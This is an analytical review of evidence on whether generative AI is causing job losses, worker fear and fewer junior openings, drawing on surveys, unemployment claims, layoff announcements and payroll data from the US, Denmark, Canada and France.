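Seeing AI do the work does not seem to be enough to make people fear it, since the workers who gained the most from it were not the most worried. In *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha and colleagues estimated that 6.1% of workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive were worried about losing their job to it, compared with 6.4% of those who strongly disagreed and 21.2% of those who were neutral. Only 6% of the workers analysed strongly agreed, which is fewer than 80 people in a panel of about 1,300, so that estimate could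 be off by a lot. The neutral group was larger, and 19% of them reported new and unmanageable demands at work since AI arrived.

That last figure fits a rival explanation, in which employers push AI hardest where jobs are already under pressure. Use and fear would then rise together because both follow from the employer's situation. Hartley and colleagues avoid using actual AI adoption in their study of job postings for this reason, since firms with falling demand may push workers to adopt AI to "produce more with less". The same objection applies to their survey, because adjusting for occupation can't remove differences between growing and shrinking firms.

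An employer's decision to adopt AI can give workers reason to worry whether or not they use it themselves. A senior content strategist interviewed for *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) saw his monthly workload fall from 1,000 pieces to 650 after his organisation introduced an AI tool. According to Gallup, 23% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all employees.

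Makridis's results on management also suggest that the employer matters. The link between frequent AI use and fear was much weaker among workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, by 11.1 points in the Gallup article and by up to 9.0 points in the working paper. It was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected. Among infrequent users, the quality of management made little difference to fear.

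Two people who use the same tool for the same work should learn much the same about its abilities, so learning alone can't explain why one of them is more afraid. Makridis argues that managers shape how workers interpret the same risk, but the risk itself may differ between employers. An employer that looks after its staff may also be less likely to replace them, in which case its workers are calm because they have judged it correctly. Fear could also lead workers to rate their employer lower. Makridis tracked the same workers over time, which controls for a worker's lasting pessimism but not for changes in a company's plans. Gallup also sells management advice, so it has an interest in the conclusion that better managers are the remedy.

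A second rival explanation is that workers who already fear for their jobs practise with AI to make themselves harder to replace. Hartley and colleagues measured hours and fear in the same interview, so their data can't show which came first. The limited experimental evidence suggests that fear puts people off AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* showed 2,000 American and British managers a video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. However, managers who want to spare their staff may respond differently from employees who want to keep up with colleagues.

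An experiment could settle much of this. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial in which Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. The researchers measured how people worked. If they had also asked Hartley and colleagues' question before the trial and again six months later, and fear had risen more among workers with access, neither rival explanation could account for the difference, because access was assigned regardless of how secure people's jobs were or how worried they already felt. Some workers might still have taken the new tool as a hint about their employer's plans, so researchers would also need to ask what workers thought AI could do.

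Without an experiment, researchers could link workers' answers to their employers' sales and staff numbers from before the AI tools arrived. If fear was already higher in the firms that later pushed AI hardest, that would support the employer explanation. To test for protective use, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether their fear rises before their hours of AI use. Until someone runs these tests, learning from the tool is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence on management makes it unlikely to be all of it.

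### What fear does by itself

Fear of losing a job can harm workers even if they keep their jobs. Hartley and colleagues cite research by Stephens, Hendren, and Karahan and colleagues, which found that workers who expect a layoff change their spending before they lose any income. They also cite Lehner and colleagues' finding that expected layoffs affect job search. This research concerns the risk of layoffs in general, and a vaguer fear of AI may have a weaker effect.

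Makridis has more direct evidence on job search. Workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job when they thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate theirs than when the same workers had no such concern. Their engagement and job satisfaction were also about 0.2 standard deviations lower, and their burnout was higher by a similar amount. Because the study compares the same people over time, stable differences in personality can't explain these results, but a bad year at the company could, since it might raise both fear and burnout.

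Fearful workers may also value their current job less. Jacobs asked people what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. People who felt more threatened by AI asked for less, by 2 to 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs cautions that pessimism might explain both the expectation of automation and the lower demands.

Many workers refuse to use AI, but fear of replacement isn't the main reason they give. O'Brien and Sanders report that in Gallup's February 2026 poll, about half of employees used AI at work once a year or less. Among those who had access to AI but didn't use it, 46% preferred their current way of working. About four in ten had ethical objections, and similar shares worried about data privacy or doubted that AI could help with their work. One contract administrator said she could make her own PowerPoint slides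 and had taken time to develop the skill. It is hard to separate pride in a skill from fear that it will lose value in a questionnaire, so the poll may understate the role of fear.

Other workers use AI but would rather not be seen doing so. A 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 53% of people who used AI at work worried that using it on important tasks made them look replaceable, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's ratings would influence who got better-paid work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, the freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they switched in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1%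 to 76.4%.

These freelancers mainly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, which is different from fearing replacement. Their caution was reasonable, because when Almog later had returning workers rate one another, the workers penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

The effects on health are less certain. McNamara and Thornton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, proposed a name for the anxiety, insomnia and loss of identity that people may suffer when AI threatens their work. They call AIRD a proposed construct, and it isn't a formal diagnosis, so Hartley and colleagues overstate its standing when they describe it as a syndrome that psychiatrists have identified. McNamara and Thornton's questionnaire has five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and they suggest that a total of 10 may warrant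 further attention. Nobody has yet validated the questionnaire or the cut-off. A person who gave the middle answer to every statement would score 10, and one statement, about having trouble imagining a meaningful future in one's career, doesn't mention AI or technology.

Studies reviewed in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* associate fear of displacement with anxiety, depression and lower wellbeing. But anxious people may also be quicker to see AI as a threat. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, concludes that evidence of cause and effect is limited and treats anxiety about AI as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems. It advises clinicians to check whether a patient's fear is proportionate to the threat. This is difficult because economists still disagree about how large the threat is.

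## Whether AI is costing workers their jobs

AI has not yet put a large share of workers out of work. Researchers have found no such losses in household surveys, unemployment claims, earnings records or the answers of company executives. But most of these studies would have missed a small loss, and several use data that end in 2024 or 2025, when AI tools could do much less than they can now.

Employers increasingly say they are cutting jobs because of AI. In the first eleven months of 2026, they blamed it for more than 140,000 planned job cuts in the US. This is compatible with the studies, because 140,000 cuts are hard to detect among roughly 160 million employed Americans.

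### Job postings and job losses by occupation

Workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put their risk of losing their job to AI at 20% over two years. The researchers also tested whether such losses had begun. They used monthly counts of job postings from February 2021 to February 2025 from Lightcast, a labour-market data company. From the Current Population Survey, they used the share of employed people who were unemployed a month later, and the share who had left the labour force, up to November 2025. They sorted both datasets into 85 groups of occupations, such as computer occupations or motor vehicle operators.

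Because struggling firms may push AI on their staff, the researchers did not use actual adoption but predicted each group's use from its exposure score:

$\hat{A}_o = c + 0.338\,D_o$

Here $D_o$ is the β score of occupation group $o$, $c$ is a constant, and $\hat{A}_o$ is the share of workers in the group whom we would expect to use AI at work. A score 0.3 higher predicts that about ten more workers in every hundred use it. This predicted adoption takes the place of exposure in the difference-in-differences equation:

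$y_{ot} = a_o + d_t + \theta\,(\hat{A}_o \times Post_t) + e_{ot}$

As before, $d_t$ accounts for changes common to all groups in a given month, and $\theta$ is the extra change after ChatGPT's release, now per unit of predicted AI use. Predicted AI use is the exposure score rescaled, so using it makes $\theta$ easier to interpret but doesn't affect its statistical significance.

| Outcome | Change per 10 points of predicted adoption | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
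| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job postings | −2.7% | 2.7 | −7.9% to +2.6% |
| Monthly moves from work into unemployment | +0.14 points | 0.12 | −0.10 to +0.37 points |
| Monthly moves from work out of the labour force | +0.03 points | 0.07 | −0.11 to +0.17 points |

None of the three estimates differs significantly from zero. They all point in the direction we would expect if AI were costing jobs, but the standard errors (the typical size of chance errors) are so large that this could easily be luck.

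### What the test could have missed

About 1.1% of employed people become unemployed in a typical month. The interval for the effect on that rate reaches 0.37 percentage points, a third of the rate itself, so the test can't rule out a substantial increase in job losses.

The evidence excludes some of the more extreme possibilities. To take the jobs of 20% of workers over 24 months, AI would have to eliminate about 0.9% of the remaining jobs every month. If most of the displaced workers spent at least a few weeks out of work, that would nearly double the rate at which people become unemployed. Hartley and colleagues also compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter and found a difference of 0.20 points, with an interval that reaches 0.58. If AI had been eliminating 0.9% of jobs a month in the most exposed quarter since late 2022, and none in the least exposed,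 they would almost certainly have seen it.

But workers' own forecasts are spread much more evenly across occupations. In the survey, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% for those in less exposed occupations. If both forecasts came true, about 0.98% of jobs in the first group and 0.72% in the second would be lost to AI each month. A comparison between occupations measures only the gap of about 0.25 percentage points, which is well inside the interval. So the test could find no significant effect even if the workers were right.

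The other 0.72% would be common to both groups, so $d_t$ would absorb it and we would have to look for it in the national figures. If AI took that share of all jobs every month and the people affected stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about eight points in a year. The rate was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so nothing on that scale has happened. Other changes in the unemployment rate could still hide a common loss of a few tenths of a percent a year.

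Timing is a bigger problem for the claim by Hartley and colleagues that workers' fears "are not borne out". The researchers first asked workers about the risk of job loss in early 2025, so the earliest two-year forecasts can't be fully checked until early 2027. Their data on job losses stop in November 2025, and their data on job postings stop at about the time they first asked the question. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are correctly predicting losses that haven't happened yet.

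The equation also averages the effect over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, so a recent effect would look smaller than it is. Suppose AI began taking an extra 0.9% of jobs a month in the most exposed occupations in January 2025. Those losses would cover 11 of the 36 months after the release and average out to about 0.28 percentage points, which the test could not distinguish from zero. Hartley and colleagues also estimated the effect for each quarter separately and found no significant change in any of them. That makes a sudden recent rise in job losses less likely, although each quarter's estimate relies on far fewer interviews.

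### A different exposure score and a fall in postings

One of the paper's robustness checks gave a very different result for job postings. The researchers replaced the β score with one from Anthropic, which is based largely on what people use Claude for. Postings then fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption (standard error 3.9, significant at the 1% level).

Hartley and colleagues are reluctant to treat this as evidence of harm, because AI use may be highest where firms were already under pressure to cut labour costs. They argue that a score based on observed use therefore has the problem they were trying to avoid.

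The objection is reasonable because software developers use Claude heavily, and technology firms were undoing their pandemic hiring at about the time ChatGPT came out. Those firms would have posted fewer developer jobs even if nobody had released a chatbot, and anyone relying on the Anthropic score would attribute that drop to AI.

However, the β score doesn't fully solve this problem, since it also rates software development as highly exposed. Firms' later decisions to adopt AI can't affect the score, but exposed occupations could still have a bad few years for other reasons. The score is also out of date, which pushes the estimate toward zero, and observed use may be a better guide to where AI is now doing people's work.

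We could learn more by checking whether postings in the high-scoring occupations were already falling before November 2022, and whether the 11% figure holds without computer occupations. The paper's quarter-by-quarter estimates cover job losses, not postings. Until someone does these checks, I would treat the 11% as unexplained. Hartley and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that their null results hold with an alternative exposure measure, since this is true of job losses but not of postings.

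With the Anthropic score, moves into unemployment rose by 0.24 points per ten points of predicted adoption, with a standard error of 0.24. Even this version of the test, the least reassuring one, is therefore stronger evidence of fewer openings than of more layoffs.

### Unemployment claims in California

Claims for unemployment benefits are a more direct record of layoffs. They cover every claimant instead of a sample, and researchers can get them within weeks. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim for exposure to AI, based on the occupation the claimant picks from a drop-down menu. It counts claims with scores in the top quarter as highly exposed, including those from customer service representatives and software developers.

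Statewide, they found no surge in highly exposed claims between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. These claims made up 27.8% of the total in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI rose in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, they rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They later fell, but were still about 16,000 in May 2026, 23% above the November 2022 level. Claims from graduates in the least exposed occupations rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by over 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state.

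The peak in July 2023 is poor evidence of an AI effect. It came eight months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it, and during the layoffs that followed the technology industry's pandemic hiring. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claims began rising several months before the release, so something other than ChatGPT must have started the increase.

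The still-elevated claims in 2026 are harder to explain. Hyman and colleagues say that pandemic-era causes are less convincing so long afterwards, but they don't attribute the pattern to AI because they don't know which employers had adopted it. They also report the number of claims rather than the rate, so if more graduates work in exposed occupations now than in 2019, claims would rise even if each person's risk hadn't changed. Employment growth could account for some of the increase since before the pandemic, but it would have had to be very fast to explain a 23% rise in three and a half years.

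To check that claims data can detect layoffs caused by AI, the researchers identified six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Staff at these employers had been filing about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people in highly exposed occupations. About 58% of the affected workers filed a claim within ten weeks.

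This shows that the data pick up mass layoffs at known employers on known dates. It doesn't show that AI did the work of the people who left, since the researchers chose the employers partly based on what the companies said. A spike at six companies is also much easier to spot than losses scattered across a state. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates the figures every month, described month-to-month changes of 500 to 2,300 highly exposed claims in the second half of 2026 as normal fluctuation, so an extra 1,000 claims a month, or 12,000 a year, could easily go unnoticed.

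Many people who lose their jobs never file for unemployment benefits. Nearly 75% of unemployed people didn't apply in 2022, according to Fortune. That figure overstates the problem for research on layoffs because it includes people who weren't eligible because they had quit or were looking for their first job. The 58% from the six employers is probably a better guide. But claims data still miss freelancers, people who quickly find another job, and many young workers who haven't earned enough to qualify.

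The latest figures show no acceleration. In October 2026, California had about 49,800 highly exposed claims, down from 50,500 in September (both seasonally adjusted three-month averages). *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that employers nationally added 165,000 jobs in October and then cut 6,000 in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The November figure is the number of people hired minus the number who left, so it can't show whether employers laid off more people or hired fewer.

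### Employers that use AI and employers that don't

Comparing occupations is a crude way to look for AI's effect on jobs, because two companies that employ the same kinds of people may use AI very differently. Denmark has the best data on this. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, journalists and office clerks. The paper follows workers up to December 2024 and updates a well-known study that the two economists circulated in 2025.

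Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no difference in how total hours worked changed, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. If AI had been on course to take 20% of jobs in two years at the workplaces that promoted it, they would have seen it. A workplace could keep its total hours steady while replacing its old staff with new people, but they also followed the people who had worked at each place before chatbots arrived, including those who later left, and found no difference in their hours either.

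Chatbot users, including those who used the tools every day, fared no differently in earnings or hours from similar non-users. According to the paper, this is because workplaces rearranged tasks to fill the time that chatbots saved. Most users (85%) said they spent this time on other work, and some had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output.

There are three reasons not to rely on this result too heavily. One is that comparing adopters with non-adopters can't reveal a loss that both suffer, a problem the economists call the "missing intercept". An accounting firm that adopts AI might take clients from a rival that doesn't, and the rival might then lay people off. An employer that hasn't adopted AI yet might also stop replacing staff who leave because it expects AI to do their work later.

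Humlum and Vestergaard tested for such losses in several ways. Their most convincing evidence is that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20% before and after ChatGPT arrived. If exposed workers had been losing out at adopters and non-adopters alike, that share should have fallen. They also asked workers directly, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Their third argument uses a model of the labour market in which non-adopters are affected only if adopters' own hours or earnings change. That is plausible for competition between firms, but the model wouldn't capture employers who cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects.

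The second reason is that everyone invited to the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so people who had already lost theirs could not appear in the comparison of users with non-users. Following a workplace's former staff corrects for much of this, but a company that had closed its whole customer support department by June 2024 would probably not have entered the sample for that occupation.

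Finally, the records end two years after ChatGPT's release, before most of the AI improvements that workers now worry about.

For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), central banks and a university surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% of the executives said AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. The average effect ranged from a fall of 0.14% in Britain to a rise of 0.32% in Australia.

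The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expected a cut of 1.4% and American ones 1.2%. Among the British firms that expected a cut and said how they would make it, about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If that split applied to the whole British cut, existing staff leaving would account for roughly 0.5% of jobs over three years, and not all of them would be dismissed.

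That is far smaller than the 20% that American workers expect over two years. Executives know more than their staff about the company's plans, and Yotzov and colleagues found that their forecasts of their own sales and employment had been accurate over a one-year horizon. But this record comes from ordinary business conditions, and nobody has yet been able to check their forecasts about AI. The executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and they have been revising their views. In early 2025, British executives expected a three-year fall of 0.8%, and in less than a year the fall they expected had grown by three quarters.

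The survey also can't include firms that have already closed or firms that don't exist yet, which may create jobs. An executive whose company loses customers to an AI service might not count the resulting layoffs as an effect of AI.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers' own statements are a separate kind of evidence. The main American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement company, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI as a reason since 2023.

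Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, as Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reported for the company. They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary of the same report. Combining this with the previous year's figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) and the ten-month totals in Blake's article gives the following comparison:

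| Announced US job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Attributed to anything else | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |

The share of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose from 5% to 21%, partly because cuts for all other reasons halved. The number attributed to AI grew by 160%, but employers announced far fewer cuts overall.

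The monthly figures are also erratic. November's AI cuts were more than 16 times October's, which can't have been much above 1,300. The jump more likely reflects a handful of large companies announcing their plans at the same time than a sudden change in how easily work can be automated.

Even if employers were right about every job cut they attributed to AI, the effect would be too small to show up in the studies of occupations. The 142,393 cuts come to about 13,000 a month. Spread over 160 million workers, they would raise the monthly rate of job loss by less than 0.01 percentage points. If they all fell on the most exposed quarter of workers, the rate for that group would rise by about 0.03 points, far too little for Hartley and colleagues to detect. The employers' announcements and the null results therefore don't contradict each other.

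Job cuts attributed to AI may not all be caused by it. Announced cuts are also only plans, which a company may carry out slowly or by not replacing people who leave. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to CFi.CN. Some of those workers will have retired by then, and much of the automation in factories and warehouses may have little to do with generative AI.

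Companies can benefit from attributing layoffs to AI. A firm that cuts jobs because its sales are falling or it hired too many people would otherwise have to admit to a problem. Citing AI makes the same cut sound like progress, which investors may welcome. Companies that sell AI can also use their own layoffs to advertise it. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft and IBM among the firms that have cited AI for large layoffs since 2025, and all three sell AI products.

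But some employers have reasons not to mention AI. Staff and customers may be angrier about jobs lost to software than about jobs lost to a weak economy, and an employer whose union has negotiated protections against technological change may prefer to give another explanation. So the count may be too high or too low, and we don't know which error is larger.

A wider range of companies now cites AI as a reason for layoffs, which is modest evidence that AI really caused at least some of them. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger of the outplacement company as saying that insurers and consumer product makers were among those citing AI in November. These companies don't sell AI, so they have less reason to advertise it, although citing it can still impress investors.

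Employers' statements about AI job cuts would be easier to check if they were more specific. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast want companies that cite AI to name the work it will change. Outsiders can't check an insurer's statement that AI will make it leaner. But if the insurer says software now processes its simple claims, they can compare the number of claims with the number of people handling them, and see whether the company quietly hires people for the same work a year later.

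### Where unions report replacement

The most specific reports come from unions. In CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), the Canadian union lists four groups in which it is already seeing job loss from AI:

- workers who produced closed captions for television stations
- medical transcriptionists in health care
- dispatch workers in hospitals
- food-service workers in long-term care

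The first two are very plausible, because captioning and medical transcription consist mostly of turning speech into text, which AI now does well. A hospital dispatcher is harder to replace completely because they also have to deal with emergencies and missing staff, though software could let one dispatcher do the work of two.

The claim about food service is surprising because most of the work is physical, and the brief doesn't explain how AI has replaced it. CUPE might mean that software now plans menus or takes residents' orders, or that homes have reorganised their kitchens for several reasons. It gives no numbers for any of the four groups. It was also asking the Senate for laws on retraining and technological change, so it had an interest in showing that the losses had begun.

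The list is still useful, because job losses in small occupations are hard to detect in national statistics. In the American classification that Hartley and colleagues used, medical transcriptionists are grouped with dental assistants, medical assistants and several other occupations. If transcriptionists made up 3% of that group and all of them lost their jobs over two years, the group's monthly rate of job loss would rise by only about 0.13 percentage points, and the researchers would find no significant effect.

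To confirm CUPE's account, someone would need to compare the number of transcriptionists with the amount of dictation before and after the hospitals introduced the software.

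## Fewer openings and narrower careers

A hospital that buys transcription software can narrow workers' opportunities without dismissing anyone, by not replacing transcriptionists who retire or leave. Employers can also stop creating junior jobs, or remove the management posts that junior staff hoped to reach.

In October 2024, 32% of US workers expected AI at work to lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run and 6% expected more, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*. Another 31% expected little difference, 13% weren't sure, and 17% had not heard of AI being used at work. Among those who had heard of it, 39% expected fewer opportunities. The share who haven't heard of it is probably much smaller now, so the figures are out of date.

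Among AI users, 42% expected fewer opportunities, close to the figure of about 38% for non-users who had heard of AI at work. Pew Research Center's figure for all non-users is lower, at 30%, because its base includes the 21% who hadn't heard of AI at work. Users were much more likely to expect more opportunities (15%, compared with 5% of all non-users).

*Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (2026), a release from the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, reports on a late-2025 survey of 3,020 Americans that asked about experience as well as expectations. In the survey, 27% of early-career workers said that AI had made it harder to get a job, compared with 25% of more experienced workers, a gap too small to mean much. The figure was 39% among people with less than a year's experience, though they were probably a small part of the sample.

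Applicants rarely learn why they were turned down, so these answers are weak evidence about employers' decisions. AI can also make it harder to get a job without reducing the number of jobs, for instance if employers use it to screen applicants or if applicants use it to send out hundreds of applications each. The survey is better evidence of how young people are reacting. JFF found that 40% of early-career workers had changed their career plans because of AI or were considering it, compared with 19% of other respondents. Some of that difference is to be expected, since people who have spent only a few years in a career have less to lose by leaving it.

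### How a company can shrink its junior staff without layoffs

A hypothetical company employs 100 junior analysts. Every year 20% of them leave for other jobs and the company promotes another 10%, so it has to hire 30 to keep the number steady. It then buys an AI tool and decides to hire only 20 a year.

| Year | Juniors at the start | Leave | Promoted | Hired | Juniors at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
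| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 83 |
| 3 | 83 | 17 | 8 | 20 | 78 |

After three years the company has 22% fewer juniors and has dismissed nobody. The share who leave each year hasn't changed, and the number who leave has fallen, so a study of job losses would show no problem. If the company keeps hiring 20 people a year, the number of juniors will eventually level off at about 67. It will then promote about seven people a year instead of ten, so the cut in hiring will also reduce the supply of senior staff.

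Hiring can also fall without any loss of jobs. Suppose other employers cut back too, so juniors have fewer places to go and only 10% now leave each year. The company then needs only 20 new people a year to keep all 100 posts filled. Graduates face a third fewer openings in both cases, but the company gives juniors less work only in the first case. Researchers need data on how many people are employed, as well as how many are hired, to tell the two cases apart.

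### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers had remained stable. The paper's August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%.

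The update follows companies that used ADP's payroll service in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their β scores (the exposure measure from Eloundou and colleagues) and compared employment with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the most exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

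Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by 11%. The rest of the 19% gap is growth that these occupations would have had if they had kept up with the others. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these companies fell by only about 2%, while employment of every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

The published figures of 13% (August 2025), 16% and 19% also don't form a series, because the first two adjust for changes at each company and the 19% doesn't. The adjustment keeps a company that cut hiring across the board from counting as evidence about AI. Without it, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so it has widened, but by less than the headlines suggest. The company-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they are calculated, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2026)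 summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers were dismissing them, we would see the opposite. Their hiring rates, however, diverged between the two groups. This pattern, which also appears in the table above, helps explain why the studies of job losses found so little.

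Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic classifies each conversation as automation, where Claude does the task, or augmentation, where it helps a person do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation. The effect was small for workers over 30, and augmentation had no clear effect on the younger workers. I find this the strongest evidence in the paper that AI caused the decline, because there is no obvious reason why a weak economy would not also reduce young workers' employment in occupations where people use AI as an assistant.

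A more direct test is to compare employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did this in 2025 with American résumés and job postings, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that study as also finding that fewer people entered junior roles. Such comparisons can mislead, since a company may adopt AI because it was already planning to hire less. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results don't settle whether AI reduces junior hiring, because a workplace can keep its total hours steady while it replaces juniors with experienced people.

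### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and other causes

Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates soon after the original paper appeared, according to Fortune (2026). US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and companies that pay more to borrow often hire less. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and the adjustment reduced the fall to 17.8 points.

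That is less conclusive than it sounds. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The timing is better evidence, because the gap has kept widening even though rates have since stabilised and come down.

Some of the decline could also be a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. In the ADP data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. They had lost all of that by November 2022 and have since lost about 17 points more. A correction should have stopped at the old level. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology companies reduces it only slightly.

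But exposed occupations had already been declining for more than two years before ChatGPT came out. If something else caused that decline and persisted, it could also explain the later losses. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, also dates similar effects found by other researchers in the US and Britain to 2022, which is early given that ChatGPT was released to the public in November of that year.

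Remote work may also help explain why there are fewer openings for beginners. Beginners may learn less from colleagues they never meet, which makes them less useful to hire. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. When they separated the two causes, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*.

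Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as the ADP data allowed and still found an effect of AI. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified juniors by role instead of age. Some young workers hold senior roles and some older workers hold junior ones, so the two studies may be counting different people.

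Education weakens the AI explanation the most. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. That interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the original estimate.

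It isn't clear that adjusting for education is right. Recent graduates may have learned less because of the pandemic, in which case the adjustment removes a real distortion. But if AI is best at the sort of knowledge people learn at university, it should do most harm in jobs with many graduates, and the adjustment removes part of the effect we want to measure. These two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so graduates' poorer education can't fully explain the pattern.

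A general slowdown in hiring could also produce part of the gap, even without AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 leave that age group within four years, so employers have to keep hiring to maintain its numbers, while most workers in their forties got their jobs long ago. Exposed occupations also depend more on people who start work at 22 or later, after university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and other occupations differ less in this respect.

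Finally, the ADP companies may not be typical. They tend to be large, and a young person they don't hire may find work at a small company that isn't in the sample. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points (with an interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They differ in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey.

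Prospects have therefore worsened for young people entering office work in the US, probably in part because of AI. I wouldn't apply the 19% to young workers in general or attribute all of it to AI.

### France and Canada

Employers in France have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since the end of 2022, and the drop is larger in occupations where generative AI can do or assist with the tasks, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at companies that report intensive use of AI doesn't differ significantly from employment at other companies.

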